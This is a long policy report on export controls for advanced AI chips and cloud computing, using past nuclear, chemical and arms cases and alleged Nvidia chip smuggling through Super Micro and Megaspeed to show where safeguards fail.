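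Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing could eventually help regulators too. A customer might use it to prove a fact about its work, such as that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities, without revealing the model. This would need further research and would work only with customers willing to provide such proof.

Cloud providers see only part of what their customers do, which makes some legal duties much more practical than others. A provider can count the chips that Chinese companies rent and ask those companies for ownership documents, but it cannot reliably confirm that they use the chips for recommendations. For the recommender exemption, it has to rely on the customer's word, perhaps supported by a contract that lets an auditor inspect the work. A customer that really is running a recommender system has little reason to refuse an audit if the alternative is applying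 for a licence.

### Privacy and the Constitution

American law also limits what the government can make providers look at. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and Lu argues that forcing a provider to open a customer's data could be one. If the provider has no reason of its own to monitor the data, a court may treat it as an agent of the government. Encrypting files supports a customer's claim to protection because it is a step to keep them private, even though they are on someone else's computer.

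Usage figures have much less protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally cannot expect privacy in information they give a company in the course of business. A cloud customer has to tell the provider how many chips it wants, and the provider needs to know the hours used to calculate the bill. Lu concludes that the government can probably require reports of such objective figures, but that the doctrine does not extend to encrypted content. Agreeing to the terms of service does not necessarily waive a customer's rights, because the terms may be too vague to count as consent.

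Lu also raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Computer code can count as speech, so an order to write a decryption tool might force a provider to "speak" against its will. Apple used a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI withdrew its request before the court ruled, so the argument remains untested for orders of this kind. Lu expects more trouble from requiring providers to give subjective opinions, such as whether a customer's model is dangerous, than from requiring them to report chip-hours.

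These objections are strongest for American customers. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico from a search by American agents, so a company in Shenzhen that rents servers in Malaysia could hardly rely on that protection. The November 2026 rule also mainly concerns ownership and quantity, the facts with the least protection. A general American scheme that examined domestic customers' work for signs of fraud or cyberattacks would face much greater difficulty.

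### Customers who split their work

A customer can also stay below a threshold by splitting its work among several providers. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of four unconnected data centres, it has 2,000 chips, but each data centre supplies only about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit if the data centre has no other such customers. Money launderers do something similar when they split a large sum into deposits too small to report, which banks call structuring.

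Splitting a training run between distant data centres slows it down, because its chips constantly exchange results and do this much more slowly between sites than inside one building. A company training one very large model therefore loses a good deal by spreading it over four sites, but a company running finished models for users or doing many small experiments loses little. Heim and Egan also warn that a country could send its smaller jobs abroad and keep its own chips free for training. Foreign cloud providers would then have no suspicious training run to detect.

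If the customer connects the four sites and runs them as a single system, they may count as linked data centres. But the four providers might not know about each other, and the chip seller would know even less. Because the rule depends on what suppliers know, a company that hides its other contracts could get more compute than the limit allows without any supplier breaking the rule.

Heim and Egan suggest that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. Competitors are reluctant to show each other their customer lists, and antitrust law may forbid it. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would let two providers discover which large customers they have in common without revealing any others. It would not detect a company that rented under different names unless the providers compared customers' ultimate parent companies, which requires accurate ownership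 checks.

They also recommend that the government collect figures every six months on how much compute American providers supply to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese accounts could show that customers were splitting their work, even if no provider had noticed anything unusual. The figures would be cheap to collect but would miss providers outside American control, including the Asian data centres that the November rule is mainly about.

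### Cutting off a customer

Despite these weaknesses, a cloud provider has a major advantage over a company that exports goods. Egan and Heim point out that nobody can retract a chip or control its use after export, whereas a cloud customer receives only computing power at a particular time, and the provider can restrict it or shut it off. A pump maker that learns of its customer's weapons programme a year after delivery can refuse to send spare parts, but a cloud provider that learns of one can stop the customer's work the same day.

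A cloud provider can be less cautious at the start than a chip seller, which has to resolve its doubts before shipping because it gets no second chance. The provider can rent a new customer 50 chips, watch how the account develops, and ask for ownership documents when the customer wants 500. This helps honest start-ups, since the provider doesn't have to turn them away for lacking a website. The provider also finds out about changes that screening before a sale could not have predicted, such as a new owner or a sudden tenfold increase in use.

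However, cutting off access does not undo work already done. If a customer trains a model for 90 days and the provider intervenes on day 40, the customer may lose most of the value of the run, though it can continue elsewhere if it has saved a recent copy of the unfinished model. If the provider intervenes on day 91, the customer has probably downloaded the finished weights and can run them elsewhere. Providers therefore need to review large accounts while the work is in progress, because an annual audit would often come too late.

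The power to cut off access also helps only if the provider is willing to use it. An overseas company that built its business on Chinese tenants would lose most of its income by expelling them. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for possible diversion of Nvidia chips, supplied computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. BIS cannot switch off such a data centre remotely. Its main leverage is over the next shipment of chips, so it still depends on the chip seller to find out who the tenants are.

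## How buyers got round nuclear, chemical and arms controls

A chip seller that asks about a data centre's tenants has to trust the data centre to answer honestly. Sellers of nuclear, chemical and military goods have relied on their customers in the same way for decades. Police, courts and inspectors have pieced together some of the deals in which the customer lied, and their findings often show which safeguard failed: the control list, the licence, the seller's screening or the check after delivery.

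### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, smuggled centrifuge blueprints out of the Netherlands. Gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that bombs need. Khan bought the parts for Pakistan's machines through middlemen, mostly from Europe, and later used the same network to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges in the late 1990s. Each has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to find about a million parts.

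Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian machine shop with about 30 permanent staff, made some of the parts. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004), B.S.A. Tahir, a Dubai businessman, gave SCOPE a single order worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million. He said the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and he sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, to advise the factory. SCOPE made 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to Italy, where officials removed five containers bound for Libya. The police list more than 25,000 aluminium parts from the containers, packed in boxes with SCOPE's logo.

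SCOPE needed no licence, because Malaysia had no law that covered such parts and did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) notes that the international lists clearly covered them. Malaysia did not pass a general export control law until 2010.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Blackford reads their report as partly meant to deflect criticism from Malaysia, and some of the facts in it look like red flags. Tinner took back his drawings whenever staff finished a component, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file with him.

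Still, a suspicious manager might not have learned much by inspecting the parts. Malaysia's nuclear licensing board examined photographs of them and said they could belong to many industrial or household devices. SCOPE told the Taipei Times (2004) that its engineers did precision milling and cutting and could not tell what the parts were for. It also said up to 30 other Malaysian firms could have made them, so if SCOPE had refused, Tahir might just have gone to another workshop.

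The sale of the metal is harder to excuse. The police said that SCOPE had bought 300 tonnes of uncontrolled aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a June 2002 invoice that also lists tubes of a stronger alloy for centrifuge rotors. This alloy is on the nuclear dual-use lists, and exporters usually need a licence for it. The supplier therefore had more reason than SCOPE to ask questions.

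Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group alone would not have stopped Khan. South Africa was a member and had the necessary law, but Blackford reports that it let a company send a listed Spanish-made lathe to Dubai, and the lathe was later found in Libya. In September 2004 South African police seized eleven containers of centrifuge parts, but the authorities apparently learned about them only from investigators abroad.

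Another South African case shows how buyers took advantage when honest sellers did not report them. The trader Asher Karni allegedly asked a French company for triggered spark gaps, high-speed switches that can set off a nuclear weapon, and said they were for Pakistan. The company told him that he needed a licence. He then went to an American supplier and said the switches were for South Africa, which required no licence. There was no system for telling other governments about the French refusal. American officials learned of the order from a tip-off and had the switches disabled, and South Africa let them go on to Pakistan.

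The Libyan order also came to light through intelligence work, not an export check, and the seizure was incomplete. Tahir told the police that another supplier's consignment for Libya had gone through on the BBC China itself, and that two weeks later he had sent electrical equipment to Libya through Dubai without trouble.

### False customers at MKS Instruments

MKS Instruments of Andover, Massachusetts, makes gauges that measure gas pressure very precisely. Chip factories and uranium enrichment plants both use them, so the gauges are on the control lists and MKS needed licences to send them to China. It applied for the licences, but its own sales staff in Shanghai had supplied false information about the customers.

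The Justice Department's *Chinese National Charged with Illegal Export of Sensitive Technology to China* (2012) describes two methods that Qiang Hu, the Shanghai sales manager, and others allegedly used from 2007. They ordered gauges under licences that the Commerce Department had issued for real MKS customers, then delivered the gauges to someone else. They also obtained licences in the name of a front company. Hu pleaded guilty to diverting gauges worth more than $6.5 million.

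Employees in the same office also supplied Iran. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* describes how Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, asked for a particular MKS model on behalf of an Iranian company. An MKS employee set up two shell companies as customers, while other employees put the names of real Chinese companies on orders sent to headquarters. Between April 2009 and January 2011, Cheng ordered more than 1,000 gauges worth over $1.8 million. According to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, he removed the serial numbers in Shanghai before sending the gauges on. A photograph shows Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, beside MKS gauges at the Natanz enrichment plant.

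The control list worked here because it brought the gauges before a licensing officer. But the officer had to judge an application based on lies, and headquarters could not correct them because the people who knew the customers were the ones lying. If someone in Andover had phoned the real companies to confirm their orders, the first method would probably have failed, but a call would not have exposed a shell company if the conspirators answered its phone. A visit to see the gauges would have exposed both methods, but BIS visits only a small share of buyers.

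The case also bears on whether an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Hu was selling MKS products and knew that the customers were false. Prosecutors nevertheless said that MKS was not a target, and the Wisconsin Project says its headquarters applied for the licences unwittingly. Treating a company this way is reasonable when its staff deceived it, but it gives a parent company little incentive to audit a foreign office that brings in a lot of orders.

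Questioning an exporter is also no substitute for inspecting the goods. Qin, who exported marine equipment to China, told American customs officers in 2017 that he sold only instruments that attach to buoys. The Justice Department found that he had also supplied underwater drones, robotic boats and sonar, including a sonar system that went to a Chinese army unit.

### Syria's licensed chemicals

Syria obtained some chemicals that can help make nerve agents by applying for them openly. After the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, the German government disclosed that between 2002 and 2006 it had licensed the sale to Syria of more than 100 tonnes of such chemicals, including hydrogen fluoride. Britain licensed sales of sodium fluoride between 2004 and 2010, and in January 2012, during the civil war, it approved sales of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride. Sarin contains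 fluorine, but manufacturers also use fluorides in toothpaste and to finish metal.

Both countries belonged to the Australia Group, and the chemicals were on its list. The exporters applied for licences and stated a civilian use. For the 2012 sales, the stated use was finishing aluminium window and shower frames, and officials accepted this plausible explanation. The exporter never shipped those chemicals, and Britain revoked the licences that summer after the EU tightened its sanctions.

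The licence decision was the weak point because it relied on a statement that officials could not easily check in a dictatorship that, by 2012, was at war. But there is no public proof that the chemicals went into weapons. The German government said it had no sign that they did, and Chancellor Angela Merkel said the evidence pointed to civilian use. Since Syria had a sarin programme, the lack of such a sign is not very reassuring.

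Chemicals are much harder to check on after delivery than machines because the customer uses them up. An inspector who visits a factory a year after it bought hydrogen fluoride can at best check whether it made enough window frames to account for the amount it bought. A company that diverts a tenth of its supply could hide this by claiming that it wastes a lot. Computing power is similar, because after a customer has used an hour on a chip, the chip itself carries no trace of what the hour was for.

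Syria had also bought precursors when the rules were looser. In 2014 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament that British companies had sent Syria hundreds of tonnes of them in the 1980s, and that Syria had probably used them to make nerve agents. The Australia Group was just starting then. Suppliers have since had to apply for a licence to export the chemicals on its list or break the law, and Dutch and Belgian courts have convicted some chemical suppliers. But a licensing officer can't tell from the list whether a buyer will use fluoride to make toothpaste or nerve agents.

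### Western chips in Russian missiles

In the spring and summer of 2022, researchers from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined Russian weapons that Ukraine had captured or recovered. Their report, *Silicon Lifeline*, identified at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components in 27 systems. Most of the components came from American companies, but US export controls covered only about 80 kinds. The rest were ordinary parts that a hobbyist could buy from a distributor's website.

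The first failure was therefore in the lists. Wassenaar controls electronics by technical performance, and a cruise missile can fly with chips that fall well below the limits. After the invasion, the United States and its allies stopped relying on performance and banned exports of whole classes of goods to Russia. They also drew up a Common High Priority List of the goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. By 2024 the list had 50 customs codes, including four for integrated circuits in the first tier. Because every shipment already carries a customs code, officials can search trade records for these goods without knowing how fast a chip is.

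Russia then bought through other countries, including China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how the Soviet Union also used third countries, smuggling and espionage to evade CoCom. But the Soviet Union did not have Hong Kong's supply of new companies. The Wisconsin Project has traced suppliers of electronics for Iranian missiles to addresses in one Hong Kong office building. One company used a secretarial firm on the sixteenth floor as its official contact. Another moved out of a nearby room before the US government put the room's address on the Entity List. As *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues, governments end up reacting to each new technique instead of anticipating it.

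Screening is also difficult for chip makers because they sell small parts by the million through distributors. A trader in Shenzhen who orders 5,000 microcontrollers looks like almost any maker of electrical appliances. Since March 2024 the EU has required exporters to prohibit re-export to Russia in many contracts with buyers outside the EU. This gives exporters grounds to cut off a buyer they catch breaking the ban, but doesn't help them detect violations.

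The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 per cent less than before the controls. Because this estimate measures spending rather than the quantity of goods received, it understates the effect of the controls if prices rose. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies found in 2025 that Chinese exporters raised the prices of controlled goods sold to Russia by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, while prices of the same goods elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. A buyer that spends the same amount after an 87 per cent price rise gets only a little over half as many goods.

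It is less clear how much this hurts Russia's army. If a $1 million missile contains $10,000 worth of chips, an 87 per cent rise in chip prices makes the missile less than 1 per cent more expensive. Higher prices hurt civilian factories more, since they have to make a profit and cannot outbid the defence ministry. Shortages, late deliveries and fake parts probably hurt arms makers more than prices do, but customs data do not record them.

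Wassenaar contributed little, because Russia is a member. In *Reforming the Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, Beck (2000) considered it the weakest of the regimes even before the deadlock. He argued that members disagreed about which buyers were dangerous, and that Russia had joined export control regimes for the trade benefits. The controls on Russia come instead from a coalition of governments that agree about the danger, but China is not part of it.

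### Can a determined buyer be stopped?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and a former adviser to the State Department, thinks that technology controls can no longer prevent a country from enriching uranium. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or materials that suppliers could control. He drew on the history of centrifuge programmes and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he examined 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. Kemp therefore wants governments to concentrate on why states seek the bomb.

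Pakistan, Iran and Libya went to great trouble to buy centrifuge parts abroad, which is puzzling if centrifuges are so easy to build. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a study of past cases, finds that enrichment has generally required more foreign assistance than separating plutonium. Kemp could reply that governments buy parts because it is quicker, not because they have no alternative. This is probably true of some of them, but it still implies that losing their suppliers would slow their programmes.

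*Frustration and Delay* (2019), by the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch, finds that supply controls delay nuclear programmes and make them more expensive, even when they don't stop them. Pakistan illustrates both her point and Kemp's. It had agreed to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but France withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. This set back Pakistan's plutonium route by many years, and the country did not start its own plutonium-producing reactor until 1998. In the meantime it had enriched uranium for bombs with Khan's centrifuges.

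Libya is stronger evidence that controls delay buyers. Albright and Hinderstein report that in December 2003, six years after its first major purchase from Khan, Libya still lacked the parts to assemble a complete centrifuge of the advanced type it had ordered. None of the rotor tubes, which are among the hardest parts to make, had arrived. Kemp attributes Libya's failure mainly to its own institutions, but he accepts that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse. If so, controls work best against incompetent buyers, who cannot easily replace what suppliers refuse. *Ringing in Proliferation* also argues that Iran, North Korea and Libya had made less progress than many people feared.

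Blackford adds that established suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s, and that without controls Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan. Controls sometimes stop a particular sale. In 2003 Germany blocked aluminium tubing for North Korea, although the tubing was weaker than the grade on the control list, because officials had concluded that it was for centrifuge casings. They could do this only because they knew about the buyer and understood the technology. Cases like this rarely become famous, so a history of evasion makes controls look less effective than they are.

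The value of a delay depends on what happens before it ends. The New Paradigms Forum's *Remarks at the American Academy for Strategic Education* compares non-proliferation to medicine, since nobody blames doctors for prolonging life because they cannot cure mortality. The comparison is fair if governments use the time. Libya's six-year delay lasted until its government gave up the programme under pressure from sanctions and the seizure of the BBC China. Had Libya kept going, the delay would have achieved much less.

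One leak can also undo years of successful control. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) describes the sale of nine machine tools, worth $17 million, that helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarines. The range at which the US Navy could detect the submarines fell from about 100 miles to five, and the Pentagon estimated that it would cost $30 billion to compensate. Comparing the two sums probably overstates the machines' effect, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. But the case is still a good reason to guard the tools that make sensitive goods more closely than the goods themselves.

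A state that takes fifteen years instead of ten to build a bomb still gets a weapon that works, because a 1960s warhead remains deadly. AI chips improve every year or two, so a company that gets them two years late stays behind its competitors for as long as the control lasts. Delay is therefore more useful where the buyer is competing to train the best models. It is much less useful where an old chip will do, as in Russia's missiles, or where a model trained two years late is still good enough for the weapon or fraud its owner intends.

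Smuggled chips have nevertheless reached buyers in China, but a buyer who wants to compete at the frontier of AI needs far more of them than Iran needed pressure gauges. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) finds that denying a country technology works only if several countries tightly control the supply, the target cannot easily adapt, and it has no alternative partner. The first condition was not met for the Khan network, which found workshops outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the third is not met for Russia, which trades with China. Supply is easier to control for advanced AI chips, but only while their makers know where the chips go after the first sale.

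## How AI chips reached barred buyers

Neither chip makers nor governments know how many advanced AI chips have reached China in breach of American controls since October 2022. Smugglers don't declare their shipments honestly, so any estimate of the total has to rely on dealers' offers, leaked contracts and criminal cases.

### How many chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate in June 2025. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from journalists who investigated particular sellers. This evidence can lead to overcounting, since two reporters may describe the same shipment or a dealer may advertise servers he doesn't have. It can also lead to undercounting,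 since skilled smugglers go unreported.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals. The figure is a minimum because the newspaper could count only the deals it found. Eight-chip servers have sold for roughly $300,000 to $500,000, depending on the model. At the higher price, $1 billion buys 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips. A year at that pace would bring in 64,000 chips, less than half the CNAS median but well inside its range.

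Criminal cases offer another minimum estimate of how many chips were diverted. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), 17 people have been charged under the Trump administration, in six investigations, over chips worth billions of dollars. In one of these cases, involving the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. At the prices above, that is 5,000 to 8,300 servers, or 40,000 to 67,000 chips. If the allegation is true and a third of the servers moved in 2024, that one scheme would exceed the lowest CNAS figure for the whole of China. But prosecutors have yet to prove most of it, and some of the servers may not have arrived.

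Assumptions about a single large customer can also greatly change an estimate of how many chips were smuggled. CyberScoop mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. At $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that is about 190,000 chips. If most of them stayed in Megaspeed's data centres, they add little to the smuggling total, even if Chinese companies rented them. If a large share went to China, Megaspeed alone could account for as many chips as CNAS estimated were smuggled by everyone in 2024.

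### Buying inside the United States

The simplest route starts with a domestic sale. A distributor in Texas that sells chips to a company in Texas exports nothing and needs no licence, so the buyer deals with BIS only if it applies for a licence itself.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case in which a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that others in the network used straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries where the chips needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In a similar case in early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China (Constantin,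 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

Smugglers using this route never apply for a licence, so no licensing officer reviews the export. The last safeguard is the customs declaration, which the smuggler fills in. Sellers could still have noticed a problem. At $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,000 chips, and a buyer of that many should be able to say where it runs them. But if straw purchasers split the orders among several distributors, each seller sees what looks like an ordinary customer.

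### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that buys chips from Nvidia and builds them into servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 and joined its board in 2023; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

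According to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, the alleged scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its performance test. Prosecutors say the group sold servers containing B200, H100 and H200 chips to a company in South-East Asia, then diverted them to customers in China.

In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer came to inspect some of these servers, which were supposedly in storage. Prosecutors say that the servers had already gone to China, and that Sun helped set up dummy servers in their place and lied to the officer. Constantin adds that the group allegedly used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to these. The Justice Department has released surveillance stills that it says show Sun and a broker working on the dummies.

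Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the board. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun entered his plea. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. Constantin reports that the company said in August that no one now in its top management had known of the scheme and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

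If the allegations are true, the scheme defeated two safeguards, the first of which was customer screening. As at MKS Instruments, the people who should have doubted the customer were allegedly helping it. MKS's headquarters could say that a distant sales office had deceived it, but prosecutors accuse a member of Super Micro's board. A company can hardly rely on its directors to supervise the sales staff if a director is part of the plot, so someone outside sales, such as an auditor, would have to confirm large orders with the buyer.

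The second weakness was the check after delivery. Asking to see serial numbers picked at random works only if each number stays with its machine. If someone moves the labels to empty cases, the inspector still finds every number. Switching on a few of the machines and having them list their processors would probably have exposed the dummies. A location check would have been harder still to fool, because it relies on a secret key inside the chip, which a smuggler can't move the way they can move a label.

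The claim that the servers were in storage should itself have raised doubts, because an AI server loses value every month and a company that has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for one normally wants it running. Storage can have an innocent explanation, such as a data centre still waiting for its power connection, but an inspector can check this by asking to see the building site.

### The indictment that links the two cases

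On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment. The new indictment adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that he, Liaw, Chang and others diverted servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

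The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao, a Chinese national, allegedly used companies he owned to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say some of these customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems.

If that is right, the buyer named on the order was not the real customer even at the first step. Checking that buyer against the Entity List would have helped only if one of Shao's companies was on it. Asking who owned the buyer would have led to Shao, and asking where the servers would run might have led to Megaspeed. But a diligent seller would still have had to decide whether Megaspeed was a problem, and the US government had not publicly said that it was.

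### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants, and no charges connected with it were public before 8 December. Its purchases from Nvidia had drawn attention long before then. That October, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a press investigation and called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

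Megaspeed's origin matters because, under the headquarters test, sellers needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company even in Singapore. If 7Road or another Chinese parent still controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips, the sales probably broke the rules even if every chip stayed in a data centre outside China. If its owners had really moved the headquarters to Singapore, the sales could have been lawful. Renting the chips to Chinese customers could then also have been lawful, because until November 2026 BIS restricted such rentals only if the supplier knew of a military or weapons use.

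The Commerce and Justice Departments' account begins in 2024, when Commerce opened the investigation after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Neither department disclosed what the agents found during the visit.

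Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, before it was required to act. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, quotes a company spokesperson who pointed out that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it. This account of the formal warnings is consistent with the departments' timeline. However, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that an American authority he did not identify had already asked for Megaspeed records in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

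A request for records is weaker than a letter. It imposes no licence requirement, and investigators sometimes ask about a customer because they suspect somebody else. But under American law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and a second request within months that also covered indirect sales makes an innocent explanation less likely. Nvidia will find any sales between late 2024 and June 2025 the hardest to explain.

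Accounts differ on when Nvidia blocked Megaspeed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority, reports that Teter testified that in October 2025 he directed Nvidia to block Megaspeed. Nvidia and the government say June. Both dates could be right if the October order widened an earlier one, for example to Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, which Nvidia also blocked.

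Teter also said that Nvidia may not have told its server makers about the block. Many buyers in South-East Asia get Nvidia's chips inside servers that other companies build and sell, so a "no sell" list that those companies have never seen stops only Nvidia's own sales. Nvidia and a server maker could both have acted in good faith while the server maker kept supplying Megaspeed with Nvidia's chips.

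According to the committee's summary, Teter said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips in a post-delivery check as a sign of smuggling. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how many chips the customer has. In a fleet of 50,000, 50 chips are one in a thousand, and a clerical error or a few machines away for repair could explain the gap. But 50 chips also fill about six servers, worth roughly $3 million, which a company does not usually lose. The sensible response would have been to find out which servers were missing.

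### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered questions under oath from two House committees in a closed 11-hour interview on 1 December 2026. In a prepared statement, he said he believed Nvidia had complied with all export laws and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them. He also said that Megaspeed, "to the best of my knowledge", had not diverted chips to China.

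Huang changed his position on one point under questioning. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he now said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, went further, saying Huang had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The two parties disagree about much else in this affair, so their agreement that he changed his position is fairly good evidence that he did.

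The Republican summary also lists things Huang did not recall or know, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company and why it had stopped selling to it. He said Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The chairmen released the transcript three days later. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and accused Huang of "willful blindness" to his role in national security.

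The number of times Huang said he couldn't remember proves little, since 11 hours of detailed questions will produce many such answers from the head of any large company. The chairmen also weren't using "willful blindness" in its export-law sense, since a chief executive who leaves customer checks to his general counsel has not necessarily avoided a fact he suspected. It matters more whether the people who did the checks saw warning signs about Megaspeed and whether anyone told them to stop looking, and Huang's failure to remember doesn't settle either question.

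### Who should have acted sooner

Officials and lawmakers also disagree about the government's part. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that links the stalled Commerce inquiry to an approach by Nvidia's lawyer, Teter. The timeline in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), which rests largely on unnamed officials, gives that approach less weight. In its account, Teter emailed BIS staff in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had permitted the contact. The staff declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

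Teter's account largely fits this version. He told the committee that he had spoken to Kessler, who referred him to the enforcement officials. He said they told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation. Teter had got involved after Nvidia executives, including Huang, met Megaspeed's chief executive and one of its lawyers to discuss an investigation by Singapore.

Export officials normally encourage suppliers to ask the government about suspect customers, and a supplier may ask because it wants to know whether to stop selling. But Nvidia says it had already stopped in June, so it is less obvious why its lawyer needed the information in August.

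BIS could have removed all doubt at any time from 2024 by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed, or by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have required every supplier to get a licence. Investigators may have held back to avoid alerting the suspects, a common reason for delay in criminal cases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has nevertheless blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, and Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, has told Lutnick to preserve his department's records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. Public Trust Tracker cites reports that Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance".

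The cases for and against Nvidia both depend on this record. If BIS suspected Megaspeed for a year without telling Nvidia, its main supplier, it is hard to punish Nvidia for not suspecting it too. But if the records show that officials warned Nvidia informally, the absence of a letter matters much less.

### What could be seen from two sales away

In the Super Micro case, Nvidia's records would show only a sale to a well-known American server maker. The South-East Asian buyer was one sale further down the chain, and the customers in China were at least two. Nvidia would have found nothing wrong by screening its direct customer, however thoroughly.

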